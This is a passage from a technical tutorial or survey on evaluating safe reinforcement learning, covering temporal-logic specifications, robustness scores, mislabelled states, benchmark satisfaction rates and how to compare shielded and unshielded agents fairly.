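Suppose the robot delivers on step 2, recharges on step 4, and delivers again on steps 5 and 7. The automaton starts in Ready and moves to Owes a recharge on step 2. The recharge on step 4 returns it to Ready, and the delivery on step 5 moves it to Owes a recharge again. The delivery on step 7 moves it to Violated, so the episode counts as a violation. The satisfaction rate is the share of test episodes that end in Ready or Owes a recharge.

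The robot may be in the same place on steps 5 and 7, with the same sensor readings, yet only the second delivery is forbidden. A policy that receives only the current observation can't distinguish the two steps. *RECREG* handles this in small environments by pairing each environment state with the automaton's state, a construction called the product. Whether a step is unsafe then depends only on the current pair. An agent with neither the automaton's state nor a memory may fail the test because it lacks the information to pass.

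Deadlines need more states because the automaton has to count steps. Another Seaquest rule in *RECREG* requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 32 states: one for no obligation, 30 for the countdown and one for a violation. Each step lasts four frames, so the deadline is 120 frames, or about two seconds of play. If the number of frames per step changed, the same formula would set a deadline of a different length.

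The automaton's output can also serve as a cost, with 1 for each step in the Violated state, but the episodic cost is then misleading because it measures how early the violation happened. The automaton never leaves Violated, so in a 1,000-step episode, a violation on step 10 gives an episodic cost of about 990, and one on step 990 gives about 10. An evaluator should instead record one verdict per episode and the step of the first violation, or reset the automaton after each violation and count the violations.

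Checking the specification does not get harder when the robot has hundreds of sensor readings, because the automaton reads only the labels. In high-dimensional tasks, the difficult part is computing the labels correctly.

### What a finite episode can refute

A safety property is a rule for which every violating run begins with a bad prefix, a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. "Never enter a hazard" is a safety property because once the robot has entered a hazard, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Recharge before the next delivery" is another.

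"After every delivery, recharge at some point" is a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, because however long the robot has gone without recharging, it could still do so on the next step. A finite run can prove that the robot satisfied a rule such as "reach the charger", but can't prove that it never will. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) separates such finite-horizon tasks from infinite-horizon ones, which describe behaviour that the agent must repeat forever. A finite run can't prove or refute a rule such as "keep visiting both rooms", as long as the robot can still return to them.

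Test episodes end, so evaluators often use $\mathrm{LTL}_f$, a version of LTL for finite traces that treats the last step as the end of time. A delivery with no recharge before the end is then a violation. Suppose a robot always recharges after a delivery if it has time, and spends 40 of every 100 steps travelling from a delivery to the charger. If episodes stop at an arbitrary point in this cycle, about 40% of them end with a recharge outstanding, so the robot's satisfaction rate is only about 60%. Replacing "at some point" with a deadline turns the rule into a safety property and removes most of the problem. The evaluator can separately report episodes that end before the deadline with a recharge still outstanding.

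Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark for robot arms, avoid the problem by writing only safety properties. One of their tasks is to close a jar and then move it, with the rule

$$(\textit{on table}\;W\;\textit{closed})\ \wedge\ G\,\textit{intact}.$$

The jar must stay on the table until it is closed, and it must never fall or tip over. The specification uses the weak until operator $W$ because the ordinary $U$ would also require the robot to close the jar eventually, and a robot that did nothing would then count as unsafe.

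### Robustness scores

An automaton's verdict doesn't show whether the robot missed a hazard by a metre or a millimetre. Signal temporal logic, or STL, uses measured quantities such as distance and speed instead of true-or-false labels, and its time operators can have time limits. It gives each run a robustness score as well as a verdict. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the score so that a positive value implies that the run satisfies the formula, and the size of the score reflects how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula.

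The calculation starts from simple conditions. If a quantity $f(x)$ must be at least $\mu$, the score at one moment is $f(x)-\mu$, as *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains. If it must be at most $\mu$, the score is $\mu-f(x)$. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the minimum of their scores, and joining them with "or" gives the maximum. "Always" gives the minimum score over time, and "eventually" gives the maximum.

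Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.3 metres from the hazard and must at some point come within 0.2 metres of the charger. A five-step run might look like this, in metres:

| Step | Distance to hazard | Hazard score | Distance to charger | Charger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
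| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The "always" part scores 0.1, the lowest hazard score, and the "eventually" part scores 0.15, the highest charger score. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, so the robot satisfied the specification with 0.1 metres to spare.

Robustness can also be tracked during an episode. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a robustness interval, which contains every final score that is still possible. After step 3 of the run above, the hazard part's final score can be no higher than 0.1 and, since a distance can't be negative, no lower than −0.3. The charger part's final score can be between −0.6 and 0.2. The interval for the whole formula is therefore from −0.6 to 0.1. Because it contains zero, the run could still satisfy or violate the formula. A safety violation makes the upper end negative, so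 the run can no longer satisfy the formula.

The satisfaction rate and the average robustness can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose Policy C has a robustness of 0.05 in each of 100 episodes, while Policy D has 0.5 in 95 episodes and −0.2 in the other 5. Policy C has the higher satisfaction rate (100% versus 95%), but Policy D has the higher average robustness (0.465 versus 0.05).

| Measure | Policy C | Policy D |
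|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | 100% | 95% |
| Mean robustness | 0.05 | 0.465 |
| Lowest robustness | 0.05 | −0.2 |

Policy D has a far higher mean robustness score, although it is the only policy that ever violates the specification. As with episodic cost, averaging lets wide margins in good episodes cancel violations in bad ones. But the satisfaction rate alone doesn't show how small Policy C's margin is. If the real robot's position can be off by 10 centimetres, it may still violate the specification with a margin of 5 centimetres. The satisfaction rate and the lowest few robustness scores together describe the policies much better than the averages do.

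Robustness also depends on units. If the specification adds "keep the battery above 20%" and the battery is at 25%, the margin is 5 in percentage points and 0.05 as a fraction. In the run above, the battery would determine the total score if its margin were written as a fraction, but would have no effect on it in percentage points. The choice of units doesn't change whether the run satisfies the specification. The evaluator should fix a scale for each quantity before testing, for example by dividing each margin by the smallest margin that matters in practice for that quantity.

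### Mislabelled states

Both measures are only as good as the labels or readings they use. The labels in *ManiGuard* come from the simulator's internal state, so they contain no detector errors, but they still depend on thresholds that someone chose. An object counts as tipped over if it tilts more than 45 degrees in some tasks, 30 in others, and 15 if it is a container of liquid. A liquid counts as spilled only if more than 15% of it has left the container, so a robot that spills 14% of a drink satisfies the rule against spilling.

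Labels from a detector add random errors, and a single false alarm is enough to fail an "always" specification for the whole episode. If a hazard detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of steps, independently, a safe policy appears to fail in about 63% of its 1,000-step episodes. Missed violations lower the measured violation rate. If 10% of episodes contain a violation and the detector misses three in ten of those episodes, the measured rate is 7%, assuming no false alarms.

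When a rule concerns order, a single detection error can also cause a false violation at a later step. In the hand-worked trace, suppose the detector misses the recharge on step 4. The automaton stays in Owes a recharge, so it treats the legitimate delivery on step 5 as a violation. How a label is defined matters just as much. If *deliver* is true on every step while the parcel lies on the doormat, instead of only on the step when the robot puts it down, the automaton treats every delivery as two and reports a violation each time.

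A single bad reading can also change a robustness score, because the score depends on the worst step. If the sensor reports 0.2 metres instead of 0.4 on step 3 of the STL example, the score for the whole run drops from 0.1 to −0.1 and the verdict flips. If it reports 0.9 metres, the score wrongly rises to 0.15, but the verdict and the satisfaction rate are unaffected. One check is for a person to watch a sample of the recorded episodes, including some that passed, and compare their verdicts with the program's.

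### Satisfaction rates in high-dimensional control

When a formula combines a goal with a prohibition, an agent can fail by not reaching the goal or by doing what is prohibited. *One Subgoal at a Time*, a 2025 paper on agents that follow linear temporal logic (LTL) instructions in continuous control, reports separate satisfaction and violation rates for five learners. On the first test formula, LTL2Action satisfied the formula in 51% of runs and never violated it, so the other 49% ended with the task unfinished but no rule broken. On the third, RAD-embeddings satisfied the formula in 86% of runs and violated it in 8%, while DeepLTL satisfied it in 81% and violated it in 1%. An evaluator concerned with safety would prefer DeepLTL, but one who saw only the satisfaction rates would choose RAD-embeddings.

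*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) presents a benchmark for such agents with four environments. In three of them, the agent observes between 47 and 72 numbers, and their tasks include driving among coloured zones and moving goods around a warehouse. Each training run produces one general policy, which is then tested on a list of formulas. Its scores on different formulas are related, because a poor policy tends to do badly on all of them. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore count each trained policy as one data point. Ten policies tested on 20 formulas give ten data points rather than 200, which widens the confidence interval.

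They average over formulas with the mean, because a median could discard formulas on which a policy does very badly, and they also report each formula separately. Their software trains ten seeds of one learner in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code, so a lack of computing time is no longer a good reason to test only a few seeds. In their tests, learners that consider the whole formula did worse as the number of propositions grew. Learners that pursue one subgoal at a time did better with many propositions but couldn't plan several steps ahead. A satisfaction rate on short formulas with few propositions may therefore not carry over to longer ones.

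Some specifications set a required probability, so the measurement has to be precise enough to check whether the agent meets it. *RECREG* requires the agent to satisfy the formula with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. In a small media-streaming task, the requirement was 96% and the measured rate was 95.1% ± 0.9 percentage points, so the policy may meet the requirement or narrowly miss it.

The largest of these tests is *ManiGuard*, with 200 household tasks for a robot arm, each in an original and four altered versions. The policies it tests are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same. Peng and colleagues ran each policy 3,000 times and checked every step with one automaton for each clause of the specification, so they could tell which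 clause a robot broke and when.

Before any training on the benchmark's demonstrations, three policies were safe in 78% to 83% of runs and almost never completed a task. Between half and four fifths of the safe runs were ones in which the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues call these runs vacuously safe, and they also report the violation rate among the remaining runs, which they call engaged. The two rates are linked by

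$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}).$$

One policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, at first engaged in 41% of runs and violated the specification in 54% of those, or 22% of all runs. After training on demonstrations, it engaged in 84% of runs and violated the specification in 21% of those, or about 17.5% of all runs. Another policy, $\pi_0$, also violated the specification in a smaller share of the runs in which it engaged, but it engaged so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. Judging $\pi_0$ by the overall rate alone would wrongly suggest that training made it more reckless. The overall rate is still the right measure for estimating total damage, since a robot that does more work can break more things.

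Runs that completed the task were not always safe either. Depending on the trained policy, 6% to 21% of them broke the specification.

Peng and colleagues also ran three of the policies on a real arm, in 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions with 30 runs each. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because a human operator judged the real runs while automata judged the simulated ones. With 30 runs per combination, chance also has a large effect on the rate of a fairly rare event. Even so, the result is a reason not to take a simulated violation rate as an estimate of the real one.

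### Forty-three rules for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) is still a useful model for testing finished agents against written rules, partly because it could check some of them exhaustively. It defines 43 safety properties for 30 Atari games (31 in the introduction). Some properties apply to many games, such as not losing a life, while others are specific, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*, a game about shooting down alien ships. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of properties was highly subjective. For example, one property in *Bowling* counts any failure to score a strike as unsafe.

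All the properties are invariants, meaning that each marks certain states as unsafe and the agent must never reach one. The full state of an Atari console fits into 128 bytes of memory plus a few registers and timers, but working out what each byte means proved difficult. The labelling functions therefore use what an outside observer could record, and there are three kinds:

- Life-count labels mark a state as unsafe when the emulator reports that the player has lost a life.
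- Reward-based labels use the score. In *Boxing*, the agent is knocked out when its opponent has landed 100 hits, so the function adds up the negative rewards and marks the state as unsafe at −100.
- Pixel labels examine the colours at certain places on the screen or follow objects across it. They detect overheating in *Assault*, for example. They took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

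The knockout label depends on everything that has happened in the match, so it serves the same purpose as an automaton's memory in LTL. Putting the memory in the labelling code works, but it makes the rule harder for others to inspect than if it were written as a formula.

Giacobbe and colleagues also identified two groups of properties they expected to be manageable. A property is shallow if a violation always results from the agent's actions in the last ten frames. Overheating is shallow because the agent can avoid it until the last moment by not firing. A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human's score. Hitting at least one pin in *Bowling* is minimal but not shallow, since the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses.

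They tested seven trained agents from five algorithms: DQN (an early deep learning method for Atari) and the later A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. Some agents used the same algorithm and differed only in who had programmed it. To choose the later four algorithms, the team ranked 29 methods by the number of games in which each was among the best, and kept those with trained agents available for download.

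Each agent played each game from 30 starting points, which differed in how long the game ran before the agent took over. Everything after that was deterministic, so the 30 runs covered every behaviour possible under these conditions, and an agent that passed all of them had provably satisfied the property there. The proof doesn't extend to other conditions. Many researchers test Atari agents with "sticky actions", where the game randomly repeats the previous action. In that setting, 30 clean runs would be only a sample, too small to rule out a violation rate of 9%. The runs also lasted five minutes at most, so a pass doesn't cover later play in a longer game.

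With 43 properties and seven agents, there were 301 pairs. In 72 of them, or 24%, the agent satisfied the property from every start. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties and satisfied the same 4, of which 3 were minimal. The other 15 properties divided the agents. IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but every agent was safe in fewer than half of its runs. In most pairs, either all 30 runs were safe or none were, so the results were not very sensitive to the starting point, and a handful of runs would usually have exposed an unsafe agent.

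How hard a rule is for a human to follow was a poor predictor of whether the agents followed it. Some agents avoided dying in games where that takes real skill, but all seven overheated the gun in *Assault*, which is much easier to avoid. The player loses a life for overheating the gun, just as for being shot, so the reward gives the agent no special reason to learn the easier rule.

Across the study, safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that maximising reward isn't the same as acting safely, and the counts support them. The correlation is hard to interpret because the list of properties includes several that an agent must satisfy to score at all. A list containing only rules unrelated to the score might have given a much lower correlation. The paper's conclusion also states that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, which doesn't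 fit a study in which no agent was safe in half of its runs.

### A shield that looks five steps ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield to two of the finished agents, DQN and IQN, without retraining them. They call it a bounded-prescience shield because it looks only a fixed number of steps into the future. It needs no abstract model of the game, since it can run the emulator itself. The tests used a bound of five steps. Before each move, the shield works as follows:

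1. It runs the emulator forward five steps, with the agent choosing the actions, and labels every state on the way.
2. If none of the states is unsafe, the agent plays its preferred action.
3. Otherwise the shield rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions. It blocks an action if every five-step sequence that begins with it reaches an unsafe state.
4. The agent plays the action it ranks highest among those that remain.
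5. If the shield has blocked every action, the agent plays its original choice.

In *Assault*, when the heat bar is almost full, every sequence that begins with another shot leads to overheating, so the shield blocks only firing. Because of the fifth rule, the shield can't guarantee safety. It may allow a move that makes a violation certain six steps later, and may detect the coming violation too late to prevent it.

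In the worst case, the computation the shield needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five steps and about 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield rarely has to check them all, because the agent's own plan is usually safe over such a short time and the shield stores the unsafe sequences it has already found.

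With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties from all 30 starts. The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But with or without it, DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none on 21. In *Bowling*, for example, the shield can't help because it checks only five steps ahead, and the throw that misses happens hundreds of frames before the violation. The paper's conclusion that safety improved for all agents across all games goes beyond its results, since it tested only two agents and many of their failures were unchanged.

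Shielding increased the agents' reward only slightly. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't prevent the violations because avoiding them adds little reward.

The shield and the test used the same labelling functions, which creates a blind spot. If the pixel label for overheating misses some cases, the shield permits exactly those cases and the test then counts them as safe. An evaluator can detect this by labelling some of the shielded runs in a different way, for instance by hand. (The shield could also run a perfect copy of the game, which the agents couldn't.)

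### Shielding with a learned model

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same games and labels, but its shield works without the emulator and is applied during training. The agent builds on DreamerV2, which learns a world model (a neural network that predicts how the game will develop) and trains its policy on imagined games inside that model. The paper adds a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, and networks called safety critics, which estimate the cost that would accrue after an imagined game stops.

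Before each move, the shield simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps each and uses the critics to extend the prediction to about 30 steps, or two seconds of play. The agent follows its ordinary policy if at least 99% of the continuations look safe, and switches to the cautious policy if six or more look unsafe. The aim is a 90% chance of staying safe over that period, and the 99% threshold is higher to allow for sampling error.

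The rule for *Assault* is "not hit and not overheated". In *Seaquest*, the submarine may surface only if it has a diver and is low on oxygen, or has six divers, or has almost no oxygen left. It must also never run out of oxygen or be hit. Both rules refer only to the current state, so they need no automaton.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
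|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

These totals cover 40 million frames of training, whereas the 2021 study tested finished agents. The shield reduced violations by 27% in *Assault* and 69% in *Seaquest*. Thousands of violations remained, as expected, because the shield depends on a model that the agent is still learning. The best score rose by two thirds in *Assault* and fell by 38% in *Seaquest*, although Goodall and Belardinelli describe performance in *Seaquest* as comparable based on the whole reward curve.

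Each figure comes from a single seed and a fifth of the usual amount of training, and the paper describes the results as preliminary. Without repeated seeds, we can't tell how much of the 27% is due to the shield. The totals also combine different kinds of violation. The paper uses *Assault* because agents tend to overheat the gun, but the total doesn't show whether the shielded agent overheated the gun less often or was only hit less often.

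*RECREG*, by the same two researchers, extends the idea to rules that depend on history. It uses DreamerV3 as the world model and five seeds for *Seaquest*. The automaton labels the agent's experience, and the world model learns to predict violations from its own memory of the game, so the agent doesn't need to see the automaton's state. Unshielded DreamerV3 also had a low violation rate on the first rule, about surfacing with a diver and not being hit, because following it is close to playing well. The two-second deadline after picking up a diver is further from ordinary good play, so it is a better test of whether the agent follows a rule when playing well doesn't already lead it to.

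The theory behind *RECREG* guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if the risks that the shield accepts at each step add up to no more than $\epsilon$. In *Seaquest* the shield accepted a risk of 1% per step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. The accepted risks can then add up to 270, and the theory gives no guarantee once the total reaches 1. Keeping the total to 10% would mean accepting a risk of less than 1 in 250,000 at each step, which is far too small to estimate from a few hundred imagined games. *RECREG* acknowledges that choosing the per-step risk freely gives up the formal guarantee, so for games of this length the satisfaction rate has to be measured in test episodes.

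## Setting up a fair comparison with a shield

A shielded agent can look safer than a constrained learner for reasons unrelated to shielding. The shield may have a model that the learner lacks, the learner may start from harder positions, or the two may be subject to different constraints. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published safe-learning results from the original source code. Once they corrected for differences in set-up, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

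### What both sides must share

Hamilton and colleagues found three recurring differences between the setups for shielded and unshielded agents. The first was where the agents started. A shield's guarantee holds only from states where staying safe is possible, so researchers tend to start shielded agents in those states. An unshielded agent that also has to start from worse states faces a harder problem. A fair comparison therefore needs to start all methods from the same states, and staying safe must be possible from each one.

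The second difference was what happens after a crash. In a crude simulator, a vehicle can keep driving after hitting a wall, so an unshielded learner has to learn what to do next, which a shielded learner never needs to do. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the episode after a violation that would be unrecoverable in reality, but not after a recoverable one such as speeding. If crashes end episodes, the evaluator should count the episodes that contain a crash, because ending episodes early keeps the episodic cost low.

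The third was in tuning. Some researchers adjusted the settings of their own method and left the ordinary learner on its defaults.

The underlying learning algorithm should match too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared shielded SAC with plain SAC and with CPO on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All methods had the same number of training steps, the same network size and five seeds. Comparing the two versions of SAC isolates the shield's effect fairly well. The comparison with CPO is harder to interpret. CPO converged much later, but that may have had little to do with the shield, since only SAC reuses stored experience. A constrained version of SAC would have been a closer match.

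### What information the shield starts with

Shields differ in what their designers supply, and so in what they can guarantee:

| What the shield uses | Guarantee if it is accurate | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full transition model | No violations, or a limit on their probability | The shield permits actions with a higher real risk |
| Abstraction of the model | No violations, if it covers everything the real system can do | Behaviour that it omits can cause violations |
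| Simulator at run time | No violations within the simulated period | The real system leaves the simulated path |
| Backup controller | Safety from every state that the controller can rescue | The controller takes over too late |
| Learned model | Usually none, sometimes a statistical bound | Errors are largest where data are scarce |

Even with a perfect probabilistic model, the designer must choose how to limit risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A is harmless, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1, so the agent may choose B once. A shield that depends only on the current state would permit B every time, because choosing B and then only A carries a risk of 0.1 from that state. An agent that chose B at all four steps would reach a bad state with probability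 $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. To prevent this, the shield has to track the risk the agent has already taken.

An abstraction can be much simpler than the real system, but it has to be conformant. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that this means including every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, with all disturbances and modelling errors. Suppose a robot's wheels can slip by up to 10%. A model that allows for 5% may let the robot brake too late. One that allows for 50% keeps the robot safe but makes it brake much earlier than necessary, which lowers its return.

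The abstraction can also contain uncertain facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) gives the example of an obstacle that is in front of the agent with probability 0.8. The shield then makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them:

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

If the policy gives equal probability to driving forward, which is 20% safe, and turning, which is 100% safe, the shielded policy still drives forward 17% of the time, so some risk remains even if the safety probabilities are right. The shield can look several steps ahead only if the designer writes the transitions into the logic program, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes can be cumbersome.

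Shields often combine a simulator with a backup controller. In the pendulum task of Hamilton and colleagues, the pendulum must stay within one radian of upright. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for up to 100 more. If the pendulum passes the limit at any point in this simulation, the backup controller acts instead of the agent. A similar shield for a car, built by Oh and colleagues, uses a learned backup policy that has to bring the car to a stop. A stopped car can stay safe indefinitely, so the guarantee extends beyond the simulated period, unlike that of the Atari look-ahead shield. But the car shield's predictions were exact because it simulated the same environment it was tested in, and a simulator would not match a real car so well.

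For high-dimensional tasks, usually only the options in the last two or three rows of the table are feasible. According to Oh and colleagues, calculating exactly which states are safe doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while Safety-Gymnasium has more than 40 observation dimensions. They therefore also trained a neural network to judge whether each proposed action was safe. This shield had fewer violations than the unshielded learners, but not zero. *FAITH* (2026) also learns its shield and backup policy, and does so while the agent is learning the task.

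An evaluator can separate the benefit of shielding from the benefit of the information the shield uses. If the shield has a model that can generate experience, the evaluator can train the constrained learner in that model first. Any advantage the shield still has is then harder to attribute to the model alone.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues call preemptive shielding masking, and they divide post-posed shielding, which corrects the agent's choice afterwards, into replacement and projection:

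- Masking, if the actions are discrete, sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action that comes either from a random draw or from a backup controller.
- Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the nearest safe action:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert a-\hat a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1,$$

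where $a$ is the action the agent proposes and $\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$ means that the shield has verified $\hat a$ as safe in state $s$.

Suppose a robot can choose any acceleration from −1 to 1, the shield has verified −1 to 0.2 as safe, and the agent proposes 0.8. Projection gives 0.2. Replacement gives either a random value between −1 and 0.2 or a backup controller's choice, perhaps −1 if it brakes hard. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. Here it could use only −0.2 to 0.2, which turns 0.8 into 0.16 and rules out hard braking even though it is safe.

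They compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum (two state variables) and a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane (six). All three methods used the same set of safe states, so any difference came from how the shield changed the actions. The tests covered five learners (SAC, TD3, DQN, and two versions of PPO) with ten seeds each.

No shielded agent violated the constraint, while unshielded agents still violated it after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average. Projection puts the agent at the edge of the safe range, which often leaves it few safe actions on the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend replacement unless the designer already has a projection method that works.

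This ranking may not hold for a humanoid or for a robot with a camera. The tests covered two small balancing tasks, and converting the safe set into a usable form takes too much computation in higher dimensions.

The result also depends on what the learner trains on after the shield intervenes. It can train on the action it proposed, on the action the shield executed, or on the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward. The penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Training on the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement moves actions further from what the policy would choose, which is a particular problem for PPO because it assumes that its data come from the current policy. A paper that reports only "PPO with a shield"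 leaves out which of the three options it used.

### Why a shielded policy may not learn to be safe

In the acceleration example, proposals of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 all become 0.2 under projection. They lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot tell that 0.3 was nearly acceptable and 1.0 was far too high. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

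The effect of aliasing depends on how the learner treats the shield. If the shield is part of the environment, the learner's critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action leads to, must learn from experience that all three proposals have the same value. The policy then gets no signal favoring the least dangerous one. If the shield is part of the policy, the learner calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the example, the executed action is $\min(a,0.2)$, which has a slope of zero for any proposal above 0.2, so the policy receives no update from that step. With several motors, the update loses only the component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage when the shield was part of the policy, although suitable remedies could make the two approaches perform about equally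 well.

A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction,

$$r'=r-w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. With $w=1$, proposing 0.3 loses 0.1 of reward and proposing 1.0 loses 0.8, so the learner can tell them apart again. The evaluator should leave this penalty out of the reported return, because an unshielded agent never pays it.

A policy trained behind a shield can be very unsafe when the shield is removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained SAC behind a shield to steer three simulated robots past four obstacles. Without the shield, 98.3% of test episodes contained a collision. All the robots still reached their goals, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute them to aliasing, in which SAC credits an unsafe proposal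 with the good result of the safe action that replaced it.

When Gadipudi and colleagues used a different learner that trained only on executed actions, the collision rate fell to 8.0%. But after they moved that policy from three robots to sixteen, every episode contained a collision. The shield had kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained no examples of how to get out of one. They then created artificial near-collision states, computed the shield's action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. Collisions fell to zero with three robots and to 7.0% of episodes with sixteen.

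### Which configurations to run

The shield can be on or off during training, and on or off during the test. This gives four configurations:

| Shield in training | Shield in test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Safety of the learner alone |
| On | On | Safety of the policy and shield together |
| On | Off | Whether the policy depends on the shield |
| Off | On | Whether a shield can protect a policy that has never used one |

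The four configurations need only two sets of training runs, since each finished policy can be tested with and without the shield. Running a constrained learner through the same four configurations as a plain one shows whether combining constrained learning with a shield helps. In the last configuration, the policy may keep proposing the same unsafe action while the shield keeps overriding it, so the agent is safe but makes little progress.

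Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different shields, learners and training data, using ten seeds for each combination. They tested the finished policies 100 times with and without the shield. The table shows the success rates of PPO agents that trained with a shield that had a backup controller. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft has to approach another slowly enough to dock.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
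|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D docking agents depended heavily on the shield, while the pendulum agents didn't depend on it at all. The penalty reduced dependence in 2D docking, but the agents trained with it did worse with the shield on. Dependence also varied between seeds, so one training run can't show whether a method causes it.

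The 3D agents without a penalty had similar success rates in both tests, but their mean return with the shield on was about −33. The intervention penalty, the distance term and the penalty for failing can together account for only about −3, so most of the loss must come from the penalty for speeding. Something seems to have gone wrong, because the shield was supposed to enforce the speed limit. Success rates would not reveal this problem, which is a reason to count violations even when a shield is on.

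If the shield will stay on in use, the "on, on" configuration is the natural comparison for a constrained learner. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal behind an ideal shield, and runs with it, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never violates the constraint. An ideal shield blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation and no others. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps the same shield in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH*, the task policy's objective has no safety term, so a poor result without the shield would not be surprising.

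Each new configuration should change only one thing. *Learning When to Act* (2026) simultaneously switched off its shield and the penalty for triggering it. Performance fell, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing each one.

### Adding an oracle shield

If a learned shield performs badly, the cause may be the constraint or the quality of the model. An oracle shield, which the evaluator builds from the true model, helps separate these causes. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used an oracle shield in five small environments with 202 to 2,000 states. Their adaptive shield is given the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities while the agent learns. The oracle uses the same method with the true probabilities.

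In one environment, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Averaged over 100 training runs, the final policies gave these results:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Keeping to the safety limit reduced reward by about 10.5 units even with a perfect model. Having to learn the model reduced it by another 11.6, while safety stayed almost the same. Without the oracle for comparison, an evaluator might have attributed the whole loss of about 22 units to shielding.

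The oracle is not a perfectly safe reference, because both shields tolerate some risk. They permit an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. The length of this look-ahead also affects safety. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the adaptive shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with a look-ahead of 100 steps or more.

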